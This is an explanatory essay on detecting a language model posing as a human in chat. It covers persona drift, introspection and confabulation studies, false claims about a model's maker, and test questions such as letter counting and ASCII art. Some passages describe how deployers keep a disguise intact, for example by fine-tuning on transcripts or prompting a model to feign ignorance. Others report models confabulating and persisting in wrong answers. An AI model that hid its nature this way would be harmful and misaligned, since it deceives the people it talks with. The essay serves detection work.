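With only one short exchange, Ding and colleagues brought back the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. The exchange restated what the model was and showed the kind of answer expected. Control exchanges suggest that this worked as a general reset, so the exact content of the reminder may matter little. But the models already had that manner from training, so it is presumably easier to restore than Danny's.

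### Changing the model itself

A deployer who runs an open model can also push the network away from the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues did this with Qwen, which made it more likely to claim a human name and birthplace. Pushing too hard made Llama and Gemma poetic and mystical, which would be a new sign that the conversation partner is a language model.

Further training on a real person's words stores the character in the model's weights, where a long transcript can't dilute it in the same way. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained three open models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then had them simulate whole meetings. They used a classifier to identify which participant the model was playing in each remark, and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting.

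With persona prompts alone, the classifier's accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss, 10 for Qwen and 4 for Llama. After training on the plain transcripts, it dropped by 5 points for gpt-oss, rose by 10 for Qwen and dropped by 9 for Llama. Training helped two of the three models, but the margins of error are wide, and the classifier identified the right speaker only 23% to 31% of the time overall. In the simulations, each model received only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the persona prompt remained a large part of the context throughout. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a trained character would persist with hours of transcript in the context.

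### What a partner would notice

Danny's style would probably weaken first. His messages get longer, he starts using capital letters and full stops, and he starts agreeing warmly before he answers. Gaps in his background might show next. A plumber, for example, might explain boilers like a manual but have no stories about customers. An open statement that he is an AI would be close to conclusive. After 102 rounds of questions about the character, one model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about an illegal drug with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant".

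Short conversations may show no drift, and some persona prompts hold up well enough to pass live tests. Drift is more likely when the partner is asked for practical help, which is also when a human is most likely to look something up. A neat itinerary in a casual chat may mean that a person asked a chatbot and pasted in the answer. That person would normally return to their own voice in the next message, so a change of style that continues into later small talk is more suspicious.

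People's tone also changes over a long conversation. They usually become less formal as they get to know someone, write shorter replies when they are tired, and pick up each other's words and phrases, which psychologists call *accommodation*. Because both people and models do this last thing, it is poor evidence that a partner is a model. A shift from casual to careful is more useful evidence, because a model playing Danny is likely to change in that direction and strangers tend to do the opposite.

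People can also become more formal for ordinary reasons, such as taking offence or moving from jokes to a serious subject. Those who run fake profiles or work from a script can drop their character too, but they fall back on their own voice rather than an assistant's. None of these experiments tracked people's tone over conversations of the same length, so the likelihood ratio for a partner who grows more formal is unknown.

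## What models say about themselves

Someone who suspects that Danny is a language model can ask him how he worked out a bill, what is on his mind, who he is and what he can do. If Danny is a model, its explanation of how it reached an answer, or its description of its internal state, could draw on activity inside the network. Facts such as who made it and today's date have to come from training or from text in the context.

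Any of these answers can be a *confabulation*, a confident account of oneself or one's reasons that a speaker, human or model, makes up without meaning to deceive.

### Explaining an answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One process estimated roughly how large the total was, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, and the model's training text presumably describes it often, but it differs from the one the researchers found in the network.

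In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) mentions calculations like this as a case where models describe themselves inaccurately. Nobody could have noticed the error in a chat, because the total was right and a person who carried the 1 would have given the same explanation.

People's explanations can also miss the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common ideas about why anyone would choose that way, so an onlooker would give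 much the same reasons. Claude's account of its arithmetic also fits this description.

Models can learn to explain themselves accurately, at least on a narrow task. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, was choosing between washing machines that differed in five ways, including noise and price. The value of a machine to him was

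U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the machine's value for feature i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values in that feature's range, and pᵢ is how much Samsa cares about the feature. Suppose p is −3 for noise and −1 for price, and ignore the other features. A machine a quarter of the way up the noise range and three quarters of the way up the price range scores −1.5. A louder, cheaper machine with those positions reversed scores −2.5, so Samsa chooses the quieter one.

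The model was shown which machine Samsa chose but never the values of p, which the researchers asked it to state in separate conversations. It learned to make good choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. Partway through training, its choices fitted the preferences of Samsa and the other characters well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

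Atkinson and colleagues could also tell accurate models from inaccurate ones by examining their internal workings. They trained 32 pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate model, and scored how much each trained component contributed to making choices and to explaining them. The two patterns of contributions were more similar in the accurate models, which averaged 0.34 compared with 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means matching. This suggests that a model describes its choices accurately when it uses some of the same stored information for both tasks. Someone in a chat can't make these measurements, and both kinds of model state their preferences in the same format.

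### Putting a thought into the network

A model's claim about an internal state, such as feeling curious, is harder to check because there is usually no measurement of that state to compare it with. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this problem with *concept injection*, in which a researcher creates a known state inside the network and then asks the model about it.

To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the network's activity just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activity for the same request with other words. The list of numbers that remains, v, is the concept vector for bread. In a new conversation, he explained that he could inject thoughts and would do so on some trials, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this question and wrote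 its reply, software changed the activity h in one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. The text was the same in trials with and without an injection, so the model couldn't learn from it which kind of trial this was.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives results for 50 words. At the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one, although a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% would still fit that result. A correct report from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no"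 was weak evidence against one, because the model missed most injections.

Lindsey also checked whether an injection simply makes the model say yes more often, and found that it didn't for unrelated questions where the right answer was no. But the result depends heavily on how the model is asked. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is much closer to what someone might ask in a chat, the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

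Even successful replies may include made-up details. When Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected it with shouting. It also described the pattern as overly intense, but the experiment can't show whether that description matches anything in the network.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the stockings study. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence unrelated to bread, asked what word came to mind, and wrote "bread" as the model's answer. Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for bread into the network's activity before the answer. This time the model said it had meant the word and made up a reason why it had come to mind, although it soon withdrew the reason as too strange. Models are poor at telling which words they produced,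 and in this case changing the network's earlier activity was enough to make one claim and explain a word it hadn't produced.

Lindsey sets four conditions for *introspective awareness*. The model's report of its state must be accurate. The report must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. This dependence must be internal to the network, rather than come from the model reading its own earlier words. Finally, the network must represent the fact that it is in the state before the model reports it. A model might fail this last condition if a researcher stimulates the network to produce the word "love" and the model says "I am thinking about love". The stimulation may only have caused the model to output the word, without the network representing anything about its own state. Lindsey has indirect evidence that models meet this condition but doesn't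 demonstrate it, and his critics have focused on it.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 words on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 4% to 32%. They named the right word much less often, Qwen in at most 14% and Llama in at most 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but the researchers ran only 30 of these on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

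Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things rather than words related to the injection. If the models could detect what the injection was about, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "butter" for bread. Qwen3 models also often choose "apple" as a secret word in Hangman, so they may produce it when they have to name something and have little information to base it on.

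Lederman and Mahowald then tried to separate noticing an injection from naming the injected word. In one test, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the word they were about to inject. Qwen's largest improvements were from 6% to 24% in naming and from 23% to 34% in noticing. In another test, they stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen noticed the change about as often as before, but it mentioned the word much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. These results suggest that the models detect that something has changed, and that the injection itself then pushes some of them towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person gets a real signal and then makes up its content.

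The injections also led Qwen to agree with plainly false statements. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At the layers the researchers consider most reliable, it said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains some of it.

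In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that some of the content does get through. They injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked whether an injection had taken place. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

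They also gave the model a list of nine concepts to choose from and read its preferences from one of the network's last layers. With the best prompt, the right answer had an average probability of 99.9% for programming and 89% for death, but the model never identified cats or bread. Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting "death" may only make the network more likely to produce the word "death", so the model could pick it from a list without detecting the injection. The explanatory document doesn't help every model. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

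### The gaslight control

A model has *privileged access* to its internal states if its reports about them use information that isn't available from the input alone. An experiment can easily seem to show this when it doesn't. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study in which researchers sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups according to the model's internal activity. The model then learned from examples to predict a new sentence's group, which looked like knowledge of its own activity. But a simple classifier that received only the words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well. In a related version, Singh and colleagues changed the groups so that a sentence's meaning no longer indicated its group, and the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger one.

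Concept injection doesn't have this flaw, because the text is the same in every trial. But Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the test by detecting that its state is unusual, without detecting that anyone has altered it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity exceeded some threshold could also pass without introspecting.

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Such a prompt could make the model's state unusual without any injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct reports and very few false alarms, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers let them choose between an odd prompt,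 a tampered network and no interference, Llama scored close to chance and leaned towards tampering, while Qwen3 mostly chose no interference.

The result shows that a model can pass Lindsey's test without being able to tell tampering from a strange prompt. It doesn't show that Claude has the same weakness, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. Singh and colleagues also accept that training could probably teach a model to tell the two apart.

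### Tracing the reports inside the network

Several groups have since looked for the parts of the network that produce these reports. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models by showing them ten labelled words and injecting a concept at one word or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Gemma 3 12B was right in 66% of trials with an injection, Qwen3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten words at random. These scores are inflated because the test used only the 300 concepts that the models located best. In trials without an injection, the models gave false alarms 12%, 11% and 37% of the time respectively, much more often than Claude had.

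The researchers traced the answers to two small sets of attention units. A set of 32 in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two units in a later layer help select the word. Making the later units attend to a different word made that word the most common answer. When the researchers reset the middle units to their normal activity, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later units still carried information about the position.

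Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that noticing an injection and naming its content depend on partly different circuits. Models noticed injections best in their trained assistant character, but that training also seems to suppress some of the ability. Detection improved by about 50% when the researchers removed the network activity that leads models to refuse requests. The paper also describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections directly. These models reached up to 95.5% accuracy without false alarms and named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in their training.

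Lindsey and the researchers who followed him have shown that changes inside a network can affect what a model says about itself, even when nothing in the text reveals those changes. Their critics have shown that some models make up the content of the change and can't identify its cause. The rest of the dispute is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the network's own states. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on that change and isn't simply a direct translation of it into an answer.

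For someone in a chat, the success rates matter more than the definition. Even after Lindsey told Opus 4.1 what to look for, it failed to report and name an artificial signal four times out of five. When it volunteers that it is in a thoughtful mood, there is little reason to think the words describe anything in the network. There is no comparable human score, because nobody can inject a concept such as "bread" into a person's thoughts.

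### Naming the wrong maker

A model can't discover who made it by examining its own activity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was. On the ChatGPT website, the model always corrected them. Through OpenAI's developer interface, with no system prompt, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. The system prompt probably explains the difference, because the website's prompt began by identifying the model as ChatGPT.

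Reasoning models needed much less help. Lehr and colleagues put four questions of this kind to o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, 20 times each and without a system prompt. The models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact name, which isn't surprising, since training ends before a model is released. According to *Know Thyself?* (2025), GPT-5 sometimes mistook "gpt-5" for a fake model name.

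In a word-association task run by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o favored whichever model its system prompt identified it as, even when that identity was false. It paired "GPT" with good words and "Gemini" with bad ones 53% of the time with no system prompt, 94% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. It also favored "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when the prompt gave it that name.

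Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found similar limits in open models. The models answered questions such as "Who are you?" with only their family and developer. They answered questions about technical details, such as their size, correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt that introduced the models as Meta's Llama usually changed the name they gave, although some replies contradicted the prompt and named the real developer.

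Indirect questions can produce many more errors. In August 2026, *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts that hid the question inside a story, a puzzle or a picture. In one prompt, a museum visitor 50 years from now presses a button at an exhibit about the model, and the model has to finish the sentence "This creation was developed by". If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Most models had 120 conversations, and those that couldn't read images had 90. The table gives the share of conversations in which a model directly named the wrong identity, for the three model families with two versions in the study.

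| Family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax (M2.5, M2.7) | 82% | about 62% |
| Qwen (3.5-Plus, 3.6-Plus) | 74% | 14% |
| Kimi (K2.5, K2.6) | 61% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever made this mistake. Models that named the wrong company usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain suspect that some developers train their models on the output of those companies' models, but describe their evidence as only correlational. Web pages and forum posts also contain many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, which could have a similar effect.

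Plain questions should produce much lower rates than these, because the prompts were designed to cause mistakes and most of the system prompts told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. The judge was also a model, and Krishna and Jain found that it didn't consistently separate direct claims from hedged or fictional ones. Counting hedged and fictional claims raises the rate for MiniMax-M2.5 from 82% to 96%. The sharp drop between versions of Qwen and Kimi probably matters more for the future, because it suggests that developers can largely fix the problem in one release.

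### Dates and abilities

Software often gives the model the date, as it does for gpt-oss. In July 2025, Lehr and colleagues got three products to output the start of their system prompts, and all three outputs included the date. Gemini's also included the time to the second. Claude Sonnet 4's output put its last knowledge update in August 2023, which looks too early for a model released in May 2025, so the model may have made up part of the prompt.

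Good figures are hard to find on how often current models get the date wrong when they haven't been given it. The size of an error would be a more useful sign than the error itself. People often forget whether it is the 11th or the 12th, but they seldom get the year wrong outside the first weeks of January. A model that hasn't been given the date could easily be a year or more behind.

It is easier for a deployer to tell a model the date than to keep it aware of passing time. Suppose the software gives the model the date only when a conversation begins, on Monday. If the other person's next message arrives on Thursday, the model sees it directly after Monday's text, with no sign of the gap, and may ask how their Monday evening is going. A human partner would know that three days had passed. Software can prevent this mistake by putting a time on every message, so it is more a sign of careless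 deployment than of a limit of the model.

Models can also be wrong about what they can do. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists claiming a different model's abilities as one form of identity confusion. An assistant that can't open links might promise to read a web page. People also make promises they can't keep, but they seldom misjudge whether they can do something as basic as opening a link.

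A network's own activity might help it predict whether it will succeed at a particular task. Lindsey cites earlier work in which models had some ability to estimate what they knew, but also notes that they sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Binder and others in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though both had the same information about that behaviour. However, the researchers had trained the first model to make these predictions, and a model that can predict its own behaviour may not be able to predict whether its answers will be right.

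People are also unreliable judges of what they know. Singh and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people may judge whether they will remember something by how familiar it feels, without direct access to the memory. A partner who is sure of knowing the capital of Australia and then says Sydney could therefore be either a person or a model.

### Bodies, makers and denials

People and models both invent reasons for what they did, so an invented reason doesn't help tell them apart. In a chat log, the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings and Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would both look normal. Models may be more likely to give a complete explanation where a person would often say "I just guessed", but the experiments described here didn't compare models with people.

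A model has no body, so any bodily experience it reports is invented, but a stranger can't tell that from the report alone. If Danny says his knees hurt after a day working under sinks, a real plumber would say the same, and real plumbers probably say it more often. Qwen's report that it felt as though it had hands is bizarre only to someone who already knows that Qwen is a neural network. A claim about a body suggests that Danny is a model only if it conflicts with something else, for example if he says his knees are sore from work on a day he said he spent in bed.

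The opposite statement, that the speaker has no body or cannot have thoughts and feelings, is much more revealing, because adults almost never say this and language models in their assistant character do. Lederman and Mahowald needed a separate scoring category for replies that denied having thoughts or being able to introspect, and Lindsey found some older Claude models reluctant to take part in introspection exercises. A persona prompt can suppress these denials, as it can suppress any admission of being an AI, so their absence is only weak evidence that the partner is human.

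A partner who names a company as their maker gives even stronger evidence of being a model, whether or not the company is the right one. The main alternative is that a person is joking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of disguised models and 0.1% of people say at some point in a conversation that OpenAI made them. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises a 50% probability that the partner is a model to 95%. On the site where only one account in a hundred is a model, the same remark raises the probability from 1% to just 17%, so it is worth checking whether the partner was serious.

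The company that an account names as its maker is much weaker evidence of which model is behind it. An account that says Anthropic made it may be running on a MiniMax model.

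## Test questions aimed at known weaknesses

Someone who doubts that Danny is a plumber from Leeds can test him instead of waiting for him to name the company that made him. They can ask a question that nearly everyone gets right but language models get wrong, or one that models get right but hardly any people do. The best-known question of the first kind is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but for years chatbots tended to say two.

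### Why tokens hide spelling

A person reading "strawberry" sees ten letters, but a model receives only a few token numbers. Software might cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and replace these with 496, 675 and 15717. The number 15717 doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's.

Most models split text into pieces chosen by *byte-pair encoding*, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as learning chunks of words based on their frequency. The procedure starts with single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The resulting tokens differ between companies. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok, so one model may fail on a word that another handles correctly.

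Models learn some spelling in training. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that a token's embedding doesn't contain all of the token's letters. When a model spells out a token, it relies on the embedding for the first letter and reconstructs the rest in its later layers.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked small and medium-sized open models how many characters a word has. Without reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of words that took up one token and 46.2% of those that took up six or more. This drop proves little on its own, because long words are harder to count anyway. A comparison with random strings of the same lengths, such as "xqfb", is better evidence. Software splits these strings into smaller tokens, which average 1.9 characters, against 3.2 for English words. Most comparisons across the six tasks showed no clear difference, but the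 models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference.

Tokens explain only part of the miscounting. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), models still miscounted when researchers made them take in a word one character at a time. *CharBench* (2025) found that counting accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurs than on how the word is split into tokens. The small Gemma and Qwen models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) nearly always gave the same number, usually "1", whatever the word.

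### Spelling the word out

A model can get round the problem by writing the word one letter at a time. Each letter then has its own token in the context, so the model can go through them and keep a tally. *SubTokenTest* (2026) cites several studies in which this worked well. A model with a reasoning trace can do this in the trace, so the other person sees only the answer. With reasoning on, the models in *SyntaxBench* got 75% of the longest words right. A model that can run code can instead get the right number every time with one short line of Python.

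Spelling the word out doesn't always help. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2026 how many e's are in "seventeen". Voice mode spelled the word correctly but said there were three e's, and kept saying so when the user objected that there were four. It also said it ran on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, which could pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here. A tester therefore can't assume that a company's best model is answering a particular question.

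### Questions with opposite answers

*Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLAIR, the first systematic test of this kind, which was designed to identify a chatbot with a single question. Some of its questions were easy for people and hard for models. One gave a rule for swapping letters (m for p, a for e, n for a, g for c, o for h) and asked how to spell "peach" under it (the answer is "mango"). Others were hard for people and easy for models, such as the weight in grams of the world's heaviest lemon. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

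| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a 30-character string | 100 | 21 | 33 | 100 |
| Respell a word by swapping letters | 100 | 8 | 56 | 100 |
| Recall long lists or obscure facts | 6 | 99 | 99 | – |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers, to within 10% | 2 | 99 | 99 | – |

The human figures come from only ten people, who each answered ten questions per task with ten seconds per question. The time limit stopped them from looking up the lemon or using a calculator, which a stranger in an ordinary typed chat could easily do. The 2% for multiplication also seems to understate what people can do. To multiply 4,812 by 6,237, someone can round to 5,000 and 6,000 and answer 30 million, which is within a tenth of a percent of the true product. Most participants probably just said they didn't know, which Wang and colleagues note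 people often do.

Even in 2023, GPT-4 answered every counting and respelling question correctly when Wang and colleagues told it to write a program. They expected later models to recognise for themselves when code would help, and warned that their method might stop working.

### Nine models with a role to play

A model running a fake account has to stay in character while it answers questions. Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (*Are You Human?*, 2024) tested nine leading models of the time in two roles, a car salesman and a scammer posing as a tax official. Each conversation began with a fixed message from the model's character, and the other party replied with a test question. In half of the set-ups, the system prompt also warned the model about such questions and gave examples.

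The simple tasks included counting the three-letter words in a short list and saying whether 9.11 or 9.9 is greater. They exposed the models in 78.4% of cases, while messages meant to make a model break its role worked in 22.9%. People failed 22% of the simple tasks, so the likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is 0.784/0.22, or about 3.6. This raises a 50% probability that the partner is a model to 78%, but a 5% probability only to about 16%. A right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.216/0.78, or 0.28, which lowers a 50% probability to 22%.

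The ratio of 3.6 is probably too high for a real conversation. Models often ignored the question and carried on selling cars, which counted as a failure. The human participants had no role to play and knew they were taking a test. A real salesman might also ignore a customer who asked him to count vowels, but nobody measured how often. Gressel and colleagues also rejected 37 of their 93 participants for seeming to use AI or finishing much too fast. Some of the fast ones were presumably careless people, and keeping them would have raised the human failure rate.

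Models also varied widely around the average. The best one got 56% of the tasks right, so a wrong answer from it had a ratio of only 0.44/0.22, or 2. Models did better when they weren't playing a character and their prompt told them only to solve such tasks. Some of the failures therefore came from the role, so scores from ordinary benchmarks, where models have no role, will make disguised models look harder to catch than they are.

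### Easy questions in 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on its 544 prompts, which come in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but they scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when a group counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every repeat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

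Those scores are more impressive because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved looking at pictures. Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures, and text is what most people would use to test a stranger.

With the best models, a wrong answer to an easy question may now make it slightly more likely that the partner is a person rather than a model. Suppose people get 5% of such questions wrong because they are tired or not reading carefully, and a top model gets 3% wrong. The likelihood ratio of model to person is then 0.6. The 5% is invented, but it is well below the 22% that Gressel and colleagues measured on their own questions.

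A fake account may not run on one of the best models, though. The weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare most closely got only 18.6% of the groups right every time. An operator with thousands of accounts has good reason to choose a cheap model and switch off its reasoning. Against such a model, asking an easy question in several versions is a better test than asking it once, although a person may well stop answering after the second.

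### How a published question loses its value

In August 2024, Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quoted an exchange in which a user spelled the word out and ChatGPT still insisted it had two r's. According to Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026), most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time. By November 2025, the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small changes to the question could still lead them to wrong answers. Gemini failed a version that added an extra r to the word and a confusing remark in brackets. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself.

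OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three. ChatGPT told one user that it had one, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports an answer of two from GPT-5.5. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have fixed only specific cases. Two tries can't establish that, since the model might answer differently next time, but training on one famous word would produce this pattern.

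Once a question is famous, articles and forum posts containing its answer go into the training text of later models. A deployer can also put the answer in the system prompt without waiting for a new model. The model may even recognise the question as a test. TechRadar asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Grok pointed out this problem and added that the question had become a popular test of whether a person or an AI understands the goal.

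People recognise famous questions too. Someone who gets the strawberry question from a stranger may joke or take offence instead of counting, and a persona prompt can instruct a model to do the same. An evasive reply is then about as likely from a person as from a model.

Developers now look for questions that their models fail. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. According to *Humanity's First Exam*, Google has published only 112 of the 544 prompts to protect its benchmark. Someone in a chat can get a similar benefit by making up a question on the spot, such as how many n's there are in an invented surname. The model can't have memorised the answer, but the question doesn't help if developers have trained the model to count letters in general.

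### Letters drawn with other characters

A harder task for models is to read *ASCII art*, pictures made out of ordinary typed characters. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, used software to draw strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 styles, and asked models to read them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four others got none right when they received the drawings as text. When they received them as images, the best score was 0.16%, from Gemini 3 Flash. (With the 500 drawings that the paper describes, a single success would be 0.2%, so the exact figure is doubtful.)

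Tokens again explain part of this. A person sees a column of vertical bars as one line. A model receives the rows one after another, and the software may merge each bar with the characters next to it, so the same stroke becomes a different token in each row. But the models also failed with images, where this explanation doesn't apply. Chong suggests they attend to the small characters and miss the large shape. He expects further training would fix this, and knows of no reason the task should be fundamentally hard for them.

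Chong did not test people, though he thinks the drawings are easy to read. They might not be in a chat app, because many phones use letters of unequal width and wrap long lines, which would scramble the picture for a human reader but not change the text that a model receives. The task also required models to get every character right, and they may do better with a drawing of a three-letter word. Failure to read ASCII art is a promising sign of a language model, but the models tested are about a year old, and nobody has shown how reliable the sign is today.

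### What websites can check

Websites have long used puzzles called *CAPTCHAs* to keep out automated visitors. The oldest kind, distorted text, no longer works against leading models. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) had eight models operate web pages containing ten kinds of puzzle. Four of the models read the distorted text correctly every time, and on uncluttered pages Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of all the puzzles.

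The researchers also checked how the models solved eight of the ten kinds. A right answer counted only if the clicks and drags that led to it fitted the task, for example a continuous drag to move a slider. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%. Models are evidently better at giving the answers people give than at producing them the way people do. However, the study has no human scores under the same rules, and a person who chats with a stranger can't see mouse movements. At most, they see when each message arrives, and a scaffold can control that timing.

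### Knowing too much

If anything, progress in AI makes the second kind of FLAIR question stronger. Newer models know more obscure facts and make fewer arithmetic mistakes, while people's abilities stay much the same. In Wang and colleagues' figures for recall, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 99/6, or 16.5, in favour of a model. Failing to answer is even stronger evidence of a person, because GPT-4 failed only 1% of the time and people failed 94% of the time.

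But a model can pretend not to know. Suppose the persona prompt tells it to plead ignorance of anything an ordinary person wouldn't know, and it does so nine times out of ten. It then answers correctly only about 10% of the time, and the ratio for a right answer falls from 16.5 to about 1.7. About 90% of models and 94% of people now reply "No idea, mate", so that reply is almost worthless as evidence that Danny is human. These figures assume that the model follows the prompt this often, and none of the studies described here tested a model told to feign ignorance.

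Excess knowledge is therefore a longer-lasting sign than miscounted letters only if the deployer hasn't thought to hide it. Developers needed years to get models to count reliably, but a deployer can tell a model to hide its knowledge by adding a sentence to the prompt. Hiding it convincingly is harder, because the model has to judge what Danny would know about every topic. He should know the normal pressure in a central heating system and probably shouldn't know the capitals of all 50 American states. Turing expected a machine to go wrong in this way, by choosing an unsuitable kind of mistake. Questions ranging from plumbing to poetry might reveal a strange boundary between what Danny knows and what he doesn't, but people's knowledge is uneven too, and a real plumber might know a lot about poetry.

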